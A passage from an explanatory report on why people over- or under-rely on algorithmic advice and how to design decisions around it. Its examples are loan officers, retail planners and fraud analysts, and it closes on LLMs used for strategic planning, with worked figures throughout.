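- **Expertise.** Professionals who make forecasts regularly gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.
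- **The kind of response.** Someone who revises an estimate can move part of the way towards the advice. The participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments had to choose one forecaster or the other.

People sometimes keep following a system's advice after seeing it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues cite older work by Dijkstra, whose participants agreed more with an argument about a logic problem when they thought it came from an "expert system", an early form of AI, rather than a person. They still did after seeing the system make errors.

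Loan officers and store planners are experienced, see at least some of the tool's mistakes and compare its advice with their own judgement. They are therefore more likely to be averse to its advice than laypeople who are advised on song rankings.

People can have good reason to lose faith in a tool after a mistake. Suppose a planner thinks that a new tool is equally likely to be good (right on 90 per cent of days) or poor (right on 60 per cent). If it is wrong on the first day, the chance that it is good drops from 50 to 20 per cent. If it is wrong on two of the first 20 days, the chance that it is good is about 99 per cent. Avoiding the tool may therefore be sensible after a mistake on the first day, but it would be an overreaction after two mistakes in 20 days.

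The clearest sign of algorithm aversion is a jump in overrides after the tool makes a mistake, including overrides of recommendations unrelated to that mistake. For example, after the tool orders 400 cartons of yoghurt because of one customer's wedding, a planner might start changing its orders for tinned tomatoes. To check whether this is algorithm aversion, the retailer could show planners identical advice on past orders, labelled at random as coming from the tool or from a colleague, and tell them afterwards that the labels were random. If planners reject advice equally often under both labels, they are sceptical of advice in general.

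### Too much confidence in one's own judgement

People may also reject good advice because they overrate their own judgement. When Agarwal and Moehring (2025) studied people checking facts with AI predictions, participants responded too little to the AI, more because they overestimated their own accuracy than because they underestimated the AI's.

In the earlier example, the loan officer was right on 74 per cent of files and the tool on 85 per cent. If she knows that the tool scores 85 but believes that she scores 90, further proof of the tool's accuracy won't change her mind. She needs to see her own results. The bank can find out which figure officers misjudge by asking them to estimate both and comparing their answers with the records.

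People may also count the same evidence twice. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues on radiologists who used AI predictions. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own information and failed to account for the overlap between the two.

The loan officer makes the second mistake if she sees the tool's 12 per cent chance of default and becomes more worried because of a missed card payment that the tool has already taken into account. In the earlier example, a missed payment tripled the odds of default. Tripling them again would raise the odds from 2 in 15 to 6 in 15, or from a 12 per cent chance to 29 per cent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that the benefit of AI advice depends on how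 much it adds to what the person already knows. Someone who overlooks this may treat the tool's agreement as a second opinion when both opinions rest on the same facts.

The sign of this would be bank officers refusing applicants the tool would accept, for reasons already covered by the tool's inputs. A bank can check for this only if it keeps a list of those inputs and asks officers for specific reasons.

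### The same weight for every recommendation

Some people follow an algorithm too much in some cases and too little in others for a single reason, which Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) call naïve advice weighting in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. People average their own forecast with the algorithm's and keep the weights about the same every time, whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't.

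Suppose the tool forecasts 100 cartons of yoghurt every Friday, which is correct for normal demand, but the planner thinks normal demand is only 80. On the Friday of the school sports day, the planner correctly expects 60 extra sales, which the tool's forecast doesn't include. The planner always settles halfway between the two forecasts.

| | Ordinary Friday | Sports day |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's forecast | 100 | 100 |
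| Planner's own forecast | 80 | 140 |
| Halfway | 90 | 120 |
| Best forecast | 100 | 160 |

The weight of advice is 0.5 on both days, but the planner relies on the tool too little on the ordinary Friday, ending up 10 cartons short, and too much on the sports day, ending up 40 short. No average of the two forecasts would be right on the sports day, because the best forecast is higher than both. The planner should take the tool's 100 and add the 60 cartons that only the planner knows about.

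Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this in an online experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Participants showed the expected habit, which increased their prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent. In a second experiment, people departed from the algorithm more wisely when they could see which facts it used. People may therefore err partly because they don't know what the tool has already taken into account.

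To detect this habit, the retailer would have to record the planner's own forecast before showing the tool's, then compare how much weight the planner gives the tool on days with and without private information. An average across all days would not reveal it. If the two weights are about the same, telling the planner to trust the tool more would improve forecasts for ordinary Fridays but make those for sports days worse. The same habit could explain why small adjustments often made forecasts less accurate at the British manufacturers, although nobody recorded the planners' own forecasts there.

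### How far the results carry over

Bengio and colleagues conclude that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. In one writing study they cite, a chatbot's suggestions shifted both the opinions people expressed and those they held. Bengio and colleagues also conclude that the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The error rate in one setting is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another, even if the cause is the same.

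In aviation experiments, participants can often find the right answer on another instrument. Skitka's students could trust their gauges completely, but a payslip that a loan officer checks may be forged. Watching gauges while steering is also more like monitoring a stream of payment alerts than deciding on a loan after a half-hour meeting.

Radiologists and loan officers are both trained, judge one case at a time, and may wait months to learn whether they were right. But a radiologist usually looks at the same image as the AI system, while a loan officer can phone the applicant for more information. Loan officers may therefore have more to add, so a rule about when to follow the AI could work for scans but waste what they know.

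Hiring is perhaps the closest to lending, because recruiters also accept or reject people based on a file. But the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study took 20 to 30 seconds per application and had no contact with candidates, so his results are more relevant to high-volume screening than to the Chinese small-business lender.

Planners are harder to compare with any of these groups because they choose quantities and see results within days. The experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues is the closest match to their work, but its participants didn't have to stock shelves or satisfy a sales team.

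### Matching traces to causes

Several causes can operate at once, so each trace in the table is a reason to run the check but doesn't prove the cause by itself.

| Trace in the records | Likely cause | Check that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss more errors in busy hours and leave documents unopened | Scarce attention | Plant similar errors in busy and quiet hours and compare catch rates |
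| Review times fall after the tool improves and stay low in quiet hours | Less effort | Reward a random group for each planted error caught |
| Staff rarely override, and nearly all their overrides are right | Blame for overrides, or good judgement | Collect anonymous first judgements and count the right ones that staff gave up |
| Decisions made without the tool get worse from year to year | Lost skill | Retest staff on comparable closed cases, without time pressure |
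| Overrides jump after one mistake and spread to unrelated cases | Algorithm aversion | Label the same advice at random as the tool's or a colleague's |
| Staff often override wrongly, with no recent mistake by the tool | Overconfidence | Compare staff's estimates of their own and the tool's accuracy with the results |
| Stated reasons repeat facts that the tool has already used | Double counting | Hide those facts in a random sample of closed cases and see whether overrides fall |
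| Staff move the same share of the way to the tool's figure every time | Constant weighting | Compare the weight of advice with and without private information |

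## Setting up the decision: who decides, what is shown and when

An organisation that knows why its staff rely on a tool too much or too little can change who makes the decision, what the screen shows, when the recommendation appears and what happens afterwards. It should settle who decides before it redesigns the screen, because a better screen doesn't help with cases that the tool or the person should decide alone.

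### Who decides

If the tool only advises, nothing happens until the loan officer acts. This suits decisions that are few and serious and often depend on facts the tool lacks, but it takes the most staff time. Alternatively, the tool's recommendation can take effect by default, with staff free to override it. This suits a planner with 400 products, who can let 380 orders go out unchanged and spend the morning on the other 20. The same arrangement is dangerous for loan refusals, because an officer who falls behind will refuse people without having read their files.

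An organisation can also cap overrides. Suppose a retailer lets the planner move the usual yoghurt order of 113.5 cartons up or down by at most 10. An unfounded change then costs no more than about £7 a Friday. If the cap stops the planner from adding 40 cartons for no good reason, it saves about £51. But on the Friday of the school sports day, when the planner correctly expects 60 extra sales, the cap limits the order to 123.5 cartons instead of 173.5 and costs the store about £170, more than three times that saving. A retailer can avoid most of that loss by letting planners exceed the cap if they name the event.

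People may also be more willing to use a tool if they can adjust its recommendations, even slightly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported this effect in 2018 for imperfect forecasting models. The nearest field evidence comes from the slider that Costello and colleagues tested, but it encouraged lenders to use more discretion instead of limiting them to small changes.

People often do badly at combining their own judgement with a tool's recommendation, which is the case for automating decisions outside a referral band. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, whereas background information about the case did. They conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine AI predictions with their own judgement, it is best to assign cases either to a person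 or to the AI, and rarely to a person who sees the AI's prediction. The same argument applies to banks, at least for loan applications where phoning the applicant would not change the decision.

### Learning to defer

An ordinary referral band sends people the cases that the tool is least sure about, whether or not people do any better on them. Learning to defer adds an estimate of how likely the person is to be right. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces the idea to papers by Madras and colleagues (2018) and by Mozannar and Sontag (2020). If all mistakes cost the same, the rule is to send a case to a person when

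chance that the person is right > chance that the tool is right

Suppose an officer has time to review one of these two files (the percentages are invented):

| File | Tool is right | Officer is right | Effect of sending it to the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five debts and an irregular income | 60% | 55% | −5 points |
| Payslips stop three months ago | 75% | 90% | +15 points |

A rule based only on the tool's confidence refers the file with five debts to a person, which makes the result worse, while learning to defer refers the file with the missing payslips.

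In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) built such a system for fraud alerts. One model estimates whether a flagged case is fraudulent, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge that case correctly. A solver then assigns the whole batch to minimise the expected cost of mistakes without exceeding the number of alerts each analyst can handle.

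Assigning the whole batch together matters because the best analyst can't take every case. Suppose Ana and Ben can each review one more alert. Ana would be right 95 per cent of the time on alert A and 90 per cent on alert B, while Ben would be right 90 per cent of the time on A and 60 per cent on B. If the bank gives A to Ana because she is more accurate on it, Ben gets B, and together they can expect 1.55 right decisions. If Ben takes A and Ana takes B, they can expect 1.80.

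The system needs five things for each past case: the facts the model had, the true outcome, one analyst's decision, the name of that analyst and the cost of a mistake. Earlier methods for teams needed every analyst's decision on every case. Alves and colleagues also train the fraud model on all cases, including those it will probably pass to an analyst. In some other designs, the model learns little from those cases, so it performs poorly when it has to decide them because staff are ill or on holiday.

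In simulated tests, the system cut the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4 per cent compared with other methods. But the nine analysts were synthetic, and seven of the eight researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. Realistic data are scarce throughout this field, and even *FiFAR* (2023), a public dataset built for such tests, contains the decisions of 50 synthetic analysts.

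Real records also cover some kinds of case much better than others. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of fraud analysts who see only the hardest 5 per cent or so of purchases, so their records contain almost nothing about how well they would judge the rest. A bank with a referral band has the same gap, and it also lacks outcomes for refused applicants. To learn where its officers do better than the tool, it has to send them a few randomly chosen files from outside the band.

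Whether a case is worth reviewing also depends on how many others are waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* treats the downside of passing a case on for review as increasing with the length of the queue, so the same file may merit a review on a quiet day but not on a busy one.

A deferral model can use only the information in its data. It can learn that officers do well on files with missing payslips, but not that a planner has just heard about a sports day. Staff therefore need a way to call up cases that the system would otherwise decide without them.

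### What the screen shows

The most basic choice is whether a tool should recommend a decision or only show an estimate. Drawing on a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) report in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that automation bias tends to increase when a tool recommends a specific action instead of supporting the analysis. They also describe a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine. Three quarters of the pilots did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. Credit scores differ from checklists, but a screen showing "12 per cent, cut-off 10" still gives a credit officer more to think about than one showing "refuse" in red.

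Whether to show the tool's reasons is harder to settle. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports the loan experiment that Lu discussed with ASU News. Evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and worked with or without the algorithm's reasons. Lu said that seeing the reasons did not make evaluators disagree much more often, but made their overrides more selective and more effective. The useful overrides came where the reasons contradicted one another, as they would if a tool counted ten years with one employer as lowering the risk and a steady salary from that employer as raising it. Differences between how evaluators and the algorithm judged applicants led to more disagreement but did not improve decisions.

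Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators did not improve on the machine's decisions when they had only a large amount of information or only the machine's explanations. When they had both, the default rate fell below that of the machine alone, and the gap between the sexes shrank. The combination seems to have made evaluators think again, and they connected newly noticed facts with others they had overlooked.

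Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) give the opposite warning in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. In March 2025, 200 people judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000, first alone and then with a model's advice. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to that advice, calculated with Shapley values. People who found the model more transparent were more likely to switch to its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. They also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with accepting wrong advice.

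This is weaker evidence against explanations than it looks. The link depends on how transparent people felt the model was, and the explanations raised that feeling only modestly. The averages and correlations in the paper imply that people with explanations gave up a right answer for a wrong one 1.14 times in twelve on average, compared with 0.85 times for the others. That difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.14). People also answered the questions about transparency and trust after finishing the task, so some may have rated the model highly because they had followed it. The researchers also tampered with the model's inputs so that a classifier with 98 per cent accuracy gave wrong advice half the time.

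The concern is still reasonable. Jovchevski and colleagues cite several works, including a review by Romeo and Conti (2025), that treat excessive trust as a main cause of automation bias. If that is right, explanations will do harm when they make a tool look competent without helping people catch its mistakes.

### When an explanation helps

The results are easier to reconcile if an explanation is a way of making checks cheaper. Let V be the effort of checking a recommendation with the explanation, T the effort of doing the whole task unaided, e the chance that the recommendation is wrong and L what a mistake costs the person deciding. Checking is worthwhile only if

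V < e × L and V < T

An explanation that leaves V as large as T changes nothing except, perhaps, how impressive the tool looks.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people. Participants looked for the exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. The explanation highlighted the AI's path, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. In small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest maze, 50 squares by 50, it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate, because following a highlighted line was far less work than solving the maze. Written directions ("left, up, right"), which people had to trace step by step, did not help in the medium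 maze.

A wrong answer in these mazes always left a visible sign of the error, but Shapley values may not reveal that a credit score is wrong. However, if the screen shows "income £2,400 a month, latest payslip March" with a link to the payslip, a loan officer can check the figure in a minute and see that the payslip is three months old.

Extra text seldom makes a recommendation easier to check. *From Text to Trust* (2025) added an LLM's written analysis to a model's predictions about people's incomes and about reoffending. Accuracy, over-reliance and under-reliance did not differ significantly between the ways of presenting the analysis. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give LLMs, cites work by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led users to overestimate the accuracy of an LLM's answers. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), however, showing people part of an AI's solution led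 them to accept fewer wrong answers than showing no explanation, and showing the complete solution worked better still.

Evidence on displaying the tool's confidence is mixed. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw confidence levels became better at following the AI when it was right and ignoring it when it was wrong. But in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), a message that appeared only when the AI was unsure made no significant difference. Confidence levels can help only if they are accurate, so a bank should first compare the tool's predictions with actual default rates.

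### Making people think first

Buçinca and colleagues mainly tested "cognitive forcing", which means interrupting people so that they think before accepting advice. They asked 199 online participants to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

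| Finding the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the advice when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The pauses helped people resist wrong advice, although people without AI still did much better on the same questions. The pauses did not raise overall accuracy, so people must also have rejected more correct advice. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 per cent on questions where the advice was correct.

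As a rough guide, if the same effects held elsewhere, a pause would raise accuracy by 19 percentage points where the tool is wrong and lower it by 5 where it is right. It would therefore raise overall accuracy only if the tool were wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With a tool that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, overall accuracy would fall by about 2.6 points, and the pause would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation cost at least 2.4 times as much as rejecting a right one.

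Participants found the systems with pauses more complex, and when the advice was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A bank that asks its staff which screen they prefer may therefore choose the one that helps them catch the fewest errors. The benefit was also uneven. Among people who enjoy demanding thinking, the share who got the whole answer right despite wrong advice rose from 2 to 11 per cent. Among the rest, it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be due to chance.

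Later tests have been less encouraging. In an experiment with 373 participants described in *AI Watchdog*, three kinds of forced pause failed to reduce bias in judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that such measures can make automation bias worse. In *Engaging with AI*, people who answered reflective questions still tended to follow wrong advice. Kokje and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, compared showing advice immediately with showing it after a first judgement and concluded that neither order suits every use.

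Taking longer to decide does not by itself ensure that people use advice well. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer kept more of their own right answers but also rejected more right advice. Those with more at stake took longer, but if anything they tended to give in to wrong advice more often. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team randomly assigned 3,793 British and American adults to receive no AI advice, advice on request, advice by default, or advice that encouraged reflection. Whether the AI reduced their biases depended on its design and on the type of bias.

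The time lost to pauses depends on how many decisions a job involves. Thirty seconds on each of six loan files adds three minutes a day, while the same pause on 100 fraud alerts adds 50 minutes. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cautions that too much disruption can add to mental load and reduce both performance and trust. Asking loan officers for a first judgement on some files may improve their decisions, but the better reason to ask is to collect the data needed to measure reliance.

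### After the decision

A reason code is a short label that staff choose when they make a decision, such as "document out of date" or "fact missing from the tool's data". Nobody seems to have tested whether choosing a code improves decisions, but codes distinguish overrides that would otherwise look the same in the log. For example, they can show whether staff disagreed with the score or with the cut-off.

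If staff must enter a reason code only when they override a recommendation, they have one more incentive to accept it. Matschak and colleagues suggest making users explain why they accept a recommendation. A bank can ask for one click whether staff accept or override, and require a written explanation only for large changes. It also needs to check the codes against the file, since officers may always pick the first one on the list.

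In a comparison by Berger and colleagues, people did better with AI when they learned which answers were right, which gives some support for feedback on outcomes. Loan officers have to wait too long for this feedback on their own loans. A bank can give them closed files with known outcomes, and it can tell them about payments missed in the first three months of a loan, as long as it treats these only as an early sign.

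Letting staff practise on wrong recommendations doesn't guarantee that they will rely on a tool appropriately. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave their participants practice mazes with immediate feedback, some with wrong advice, and people still accepted wrong exits afterwards. Since everyone had the practice, the experiments can't show whether it helped. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review, mentions a training programme that reduced bias by letting people learn from watching others, but it comes from research on human advice and led people to take more of that advice. A bank that trains officers on wrong recommendations should include right ones as well, or the training may only teach them to reject the tool's advice.

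Rewards matter too. In one of the maze experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a right answer earned them more money. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that officers made better use of what they learned from borrowers once the lender judged them on the quality as well as the quantity of their loans.

### A worked set-up for the loan officer

The following set-up applies these results to the loan officer. **All its numbers are illustrative**, and a bank should replace them with its own. The bank receives 2,500 applications a month for loans of £10,000. As before, a review costs £40, and the bank gains £600 on a repaid loan and loses £5,400 on a default, so its cut-off is a 10 per cent chance of default.

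To choose which band of scores to review, the bank estimates what a review finds at different scores. Below the cut-off, the officer looks for hidden risks among applicants who would otherwise be approved, and above it she looks for safe applicants who would otherwise be refused.

| Predicted chance of default | What reviews find | Value per file reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | One in 20 is really at 21% | £33 |
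| 5% | One in 10 is really at 21% | £66 |
| 20% | One in 8 is really at 4% | £45 |
| 30% | One in 20 is really at 4% | £18 |

Reviews earn more than they cost only for applications between 5 and 20 per cent, so the tool approves applications below that band and refuses those above it. If the law requires a person to consider every refusal, the bank must also send officers the applications above 20 per cent, even though reviewing them costs more than it earns.

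Files with a missing or outdated document go to an officer whatever their score. Without this rule, the tool would automatically approve an applicant with a 4 per cent score whose latest payslip is three months old. The bank also sends officers a random 2 per cent of the remaining files to check whether the band is in the right place. Five officers handle about 600 files a month from the band and the document rule, plus 38 random files and 40 closed test files, which comes to six or seven files a day each. Half of the test files carry a wrong recommendation.

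The officer's screen shows the documents with their dates, and a warning where one is missing. The score appears as "12 in 100 similar applicants defaulted; cut-off 10". Below it are the three facts that affected the score most, each with a link to its source, and a list of information the tool lacks, such as why a debt rose. No answer is preselected, and granting and refusing take the same number of clicks.

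**The order of steps.**

1. The officer reads the documents. On one file in five, chosen at random, the score stays hidden until she has recorded "grant" or "refuse".
2. She checks the three facts against their sources and looks for reasons that contradict one another.
3. If something is missing that could change the decision, she phones the applicant.
4. She decides and picks a reason code, whether or not she agrees with the tool.
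5. If she wants to grant a loan with a score above 15 per cent, a second officer judges the file without seeing her decision.

**The monthly figures.** Most of these cover several months, because a single month contains too few cases.

| Figure | Value that triggers a change | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught, out of the last 60 | Fewer than 36 | Compares busy and quiet hours, then shortens the queue or rewards catches |
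| Right recommendations overridden, out of the last 60 closed test files | More than 15 | Shows officers their own results beside the tool's |
| Disagreements in which the officer adopts the tool's answer, out of the last 100 | More than 90 or fewer than 40 | Has an expert judge a sample of them to see who was right |
| Defaults among the last 100 finished loans granted against the tool's advice | More than 15 | Requires a second officer for all such loans |
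| Overrides in a month that cite the same missing fact | 20 or more | Adds the fact to the tool's data |
| Files per officer per day | More than eight for a week | Narrows the band to 6–18 per cent until the queue clears |
| Value of reviews near either edge of the band | Less than £40 a file for six months | Moves that edge inwards |

The trigger values allow for chance. A team that catches 75 per cent of planted errors on average would catch fewer than 36 out of 60 less than one time in 100. A team that catches only half on average would catch fewer than 36 about nine times in ten. Loans granted against the tool's advice break even at 10 defaults in 100. At that underlying rate, more than 15 in 100 would default by chance about one time in 25.

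When a figure crosses its trigger, the bank should change one thing at a time and, where it can, only for a random half of the files. If it narrows the band and redesigns the screen in the same month, it won't know which change affected the figures.

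## Using the tools for strategic decisions

The checks in the loan officer's set-up need hundreds of similar decisions whose results the bank eventually sees. A retailer that builds a warehouse every five years would make only 20 such decisions in a century, and it could learn little about the latest from the early ones. Its board therefore can't tell from its own record whether it follows a tool's advice on sites too often or too rarely.

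Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, list other reasons why strategic decisions are hard. The stakes are high, the parts of the decision depend on one another, the firm can only partly reverse its commitments, and feedback comes late and is hard to interpret. Directors may also disagree about the aim. If one wants lower costs, another wants faster delivery, and a third wants to keep a competitor out, they have no agreed standard for judging a recommendation.

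Strategic decisions also have no fixed set of options. A loan officer can grant or refuse a loan, but when a company decides where to put a warehouse, someone first has to come up with possible sites. A tool that suggests those sites influences the decision before it ranks them.

A firm can still check the forecasts behind a strategic recommendation. Advice on the choice of a site, for example, depends on forecasts of demand, rents and fuel prices, and the firm can later compare each one with what happened. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, an introductory essay to a 2026 journal issue on the subject, predicts that AI will enter strategy through the tasks where its performance is easiest to measure, which may not be the tasks that involve the deepest reasoning.

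### Scenarios and stress tests

A scenario simulation recalculates a plan under several sets of assumptions. A stress test is one that uses deliberately bad assumptions. Suppose a bank is considering a new region, where it expects to make 10,000 loans. On the terms used earlier, it gains £600 on each repaid loan and loses £5,400 on each default.

| Scenario | Default rate | Result on 10,000 loans |
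|---|---|---|
| Expected | 6% | +£2.4 million |
| Recession | 14% | −£2.4 million |
| Severe recession | 20% | −£6.0 million |

If the bank can afford to lose £4 million, it would survive the first recession but not the second. The test doesn't show how likely either recession is, so the bank can use it to rule out a plan that would ruin it, but not to show that a survivable plan is worth pursuing. The test's severity also depends on the default rates someone chose for it.

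### Choosing a warehouse site

A network-design tool chooses which sites to open and which customers each should serve, usually to minimize the total cost of buildings and transport. Suppose a retailer needs one warehouse to supply 80,000 pallets a year to two regions, north and south. Whichever region grows will take 60,000 pallets, and the other will take 20,000.

Delivering a pallet costs £10 within the warehouse's own region and £30 to the other region. From a site halfway between the two, it costs £20 to either. The building costs £1.0 million a year in the north, £1.4 million in the south and £1.1 million halfway. If the north grows, the northern site delivers 60,000 pallets a year to the north and 20,000 to the south, and costs £1.0 million + 60,000 × £10 + 20,000 × £30 = £2.2 million a year.

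| Site | Yearly cost if the north grows | Yearly cost if the south grows |
|---|---|---|
| North | £2.2 million | £3.0 million |
| South | £3.4 million | £2.6 million |
| Halfway | £2.7 million | £2.7 million |

Let p be the chance that the north grows. The expected yearly costs, in millions of pounds, are

north = 2.2p + 3.0(1 − p) = 3.0 − 0.8p

south = 3.4p + 2.6(1 − p) = 2.6 + 0.8p

halfway = 2.7

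The southern site is cheapest if p is below 12.5 per cent, the halfway site if p is between 12.5 and 37.5 per cent, and the northern site if p is higher. A board should ask for these switching points as well as the recommendation. Directors need to settle a disagreement about p only if their estimates fall on different sides of a switching point, as 30 and 45 per cent do. If their estimates range from 45 to 70 per cent, the northern site is cheapest throughout.

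The example also shows how much the tool's recommendation depends on which options people enter. If nobody enters the halfway site, the tool will recommend the north whenever p is above 25 per cent. At 30 per cent, the north would cost £60,000 a year more than the halfway site, but the tool's output would not show this.

People sometimes disagree with the tool for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. At 50 per cent, the tool recommends the northern site, which costs £2.6 million a year on average. A director who mainly wants to avoid a bad year may prefer the halfway site, which costs £100,000 more on average but never reaches £3.0 million. Overriding the tool in this case isn't under-reliance, because the director accepts its calculations but doesn't share its aim of finding the lowest average cost.

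Waiting may be worth paying for because the retailer can't easily undo its choice. If it knew which region would grow, it could build in the right one and pay £2.4 million a year on average, £200,000 less than its best choice at 50 per cent. That would save £1.8 million over nine years, so renting space for a year would be worthwhile if it showed which region would grow and added less than that to the retailer's costs. A tool that compares only the three sites won't recommend renting first.

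### LLMs that draft and judge strategies

LLMs can produce the options themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) asked GPT-4 for three events that could make business schools obsolete. It named personalised teaching by AI, employers who value practical skills over degrees, and short online courses. When asked to attack a school's plan for spending a billion-dollar gift, it produced 15 objections. The researchers found the answers reasonable but noted that the three events reflect concerns the industry already discusses. A board could use such a list to check for obvious threats it has missed, though the list may not include threats that nobody has thought of.

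The same researchers tested whole business plans, using ten that founders had submitted to a European start-up programme. They gave GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, only each founder's description of the problem, and it wrote the rest of the plan. They asked 250 people with investment experience to rate one version of each plan, without telling them who had written it. Raters scored the LLM's versions 0.14 standard deviations higher and were 5 percentage points more likely to recommend accepting them. The advantage came from the five plans that the programme had rejected. On the five it had accepted, the LLM's versions scored about the same as the founders'.

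Ten plans is a small sample, and a plan that investors like may still fail. The LLM also started from problems that founders had already found and described, and finding and describing those problems may be the hardest part.

In a second study, GPT-3.5 scored 138 plans from a start-up competition, and its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the judges' averages. The judges often disagreed with one another, and their individual scores agreed at only 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With about four judges per plan, two separate panels should agree at about 0.57, so GPT-3.5 agreed with the judges almost as closely as a second panel would.

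A single answer from an LLM can be much less dependable. In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) asked LLMs from five developers which of two business models was more likely to succeed, then repeated the question with the order reversed. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*, GPT-4 Turbo chose the same business model both times in up to 80.9 per cent of pairs, while GPT-3.5 did so in as few as 29.9 per cent. Random choices would match half the time, so GPT-3.5 was often choosing based on the order of the options.

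Pooling many answers across AI models, roles and prompts worked better. The pooled scores correlated with human experts' scores at about 0.67 in both of the study's samples of 60 business models each. Most of the improvement came from the number of answers rather than their variety. The AI models tested are old, but a manager can still check a recommendation with almost no effort by asking twice with the options swapped and disregarding the answer if it changes.

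Agreement with experts is useful only if the experts are right. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), tested predictions against real outcomes. It used 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and had launched after every tested model's training data ended. The task was to predict which project in each pair would raise more.

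| Forecaster | Pairs in the right order | Correlation with the final ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 20 LLMs | 79% | 0.74 |
| Best of three investors with MBA training | 67% | 0.45 |
| 346 managers, combined | 56% | 0.19 |
| Worst of the three investors | 52% | 0.04 |

Averaging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave a correlation of 0.67, worse than Gemini alone. The gap between Gemini and that investor could be due to chance (p = 0.063), and the researchers identified the best model only after seeing the results. General benchmarks would have been a poor way to pick that model beforehand, because the Claude models ranked near the bottom here despite doing well on most common ones. In a second sample of 26 projects, the models did slightly worse, though most of the strongest models stayed near the top.

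Picking the few big winners also matters more to an investor than ranking every project correctly. One project raised $481,926, more than a third of the money raised by all 30. Overall, the managers' combined ranking was hardly better than guessing, but its top five projects raised 85 per cent as much as the true top five, compared with about 50 per cent for the best investor's top five.

The Kickstarter results are better evidence for using LLMs to screen many small proposals than for using them to make one large decision, such as whether to buy a competitor. Kickstarter campaigns end within weeks and resemble thousands of earlier ones, while an acquisition takes longer to play out and has fewer close precedents.

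### Running a simulated company

Simulations can test a series of connected decisions. Allen and McDonald ran 34 LLMs through a business-school exercise in which a battery company divides its research budget between an established technology and a new one over eight periods. They masked names so the models couldn't recognise the exercise, and compared the models' scores with those of 249 MBA students.

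Models improved until early 2025, when o3-mini, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 beat the students' average. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, all released later that year, scored below it because they invested too little in the new technology, though they earned high profits. The score combined total profit, total revenue and final revenue from the new technology, so a board that wanted cash from a declining business might still prefer these models.

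In another simulation, researchers at the University of Cambridge compared GPT-4o with 344 students and bank managers at running a virtual car company. Heise's *AI as boss* reports that GPT-4o did better on many key metrics but coped badly with unexpected events. An average score over calm and turbulent periods would hide that weakness, although boards are most likely to want advice in turbulent periods.

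### What happens when managers consult them

Tests of LLMs alone don't show how managers use their advice. In an experiment described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2025, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders asked more than 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Some then discussed the forecast with colleagues, others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone forecast again. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their new forecasts were less accurate than the discussion group's. All the forecasts were for one share, so a better month for Nvidia might have reversed the accuracy result.

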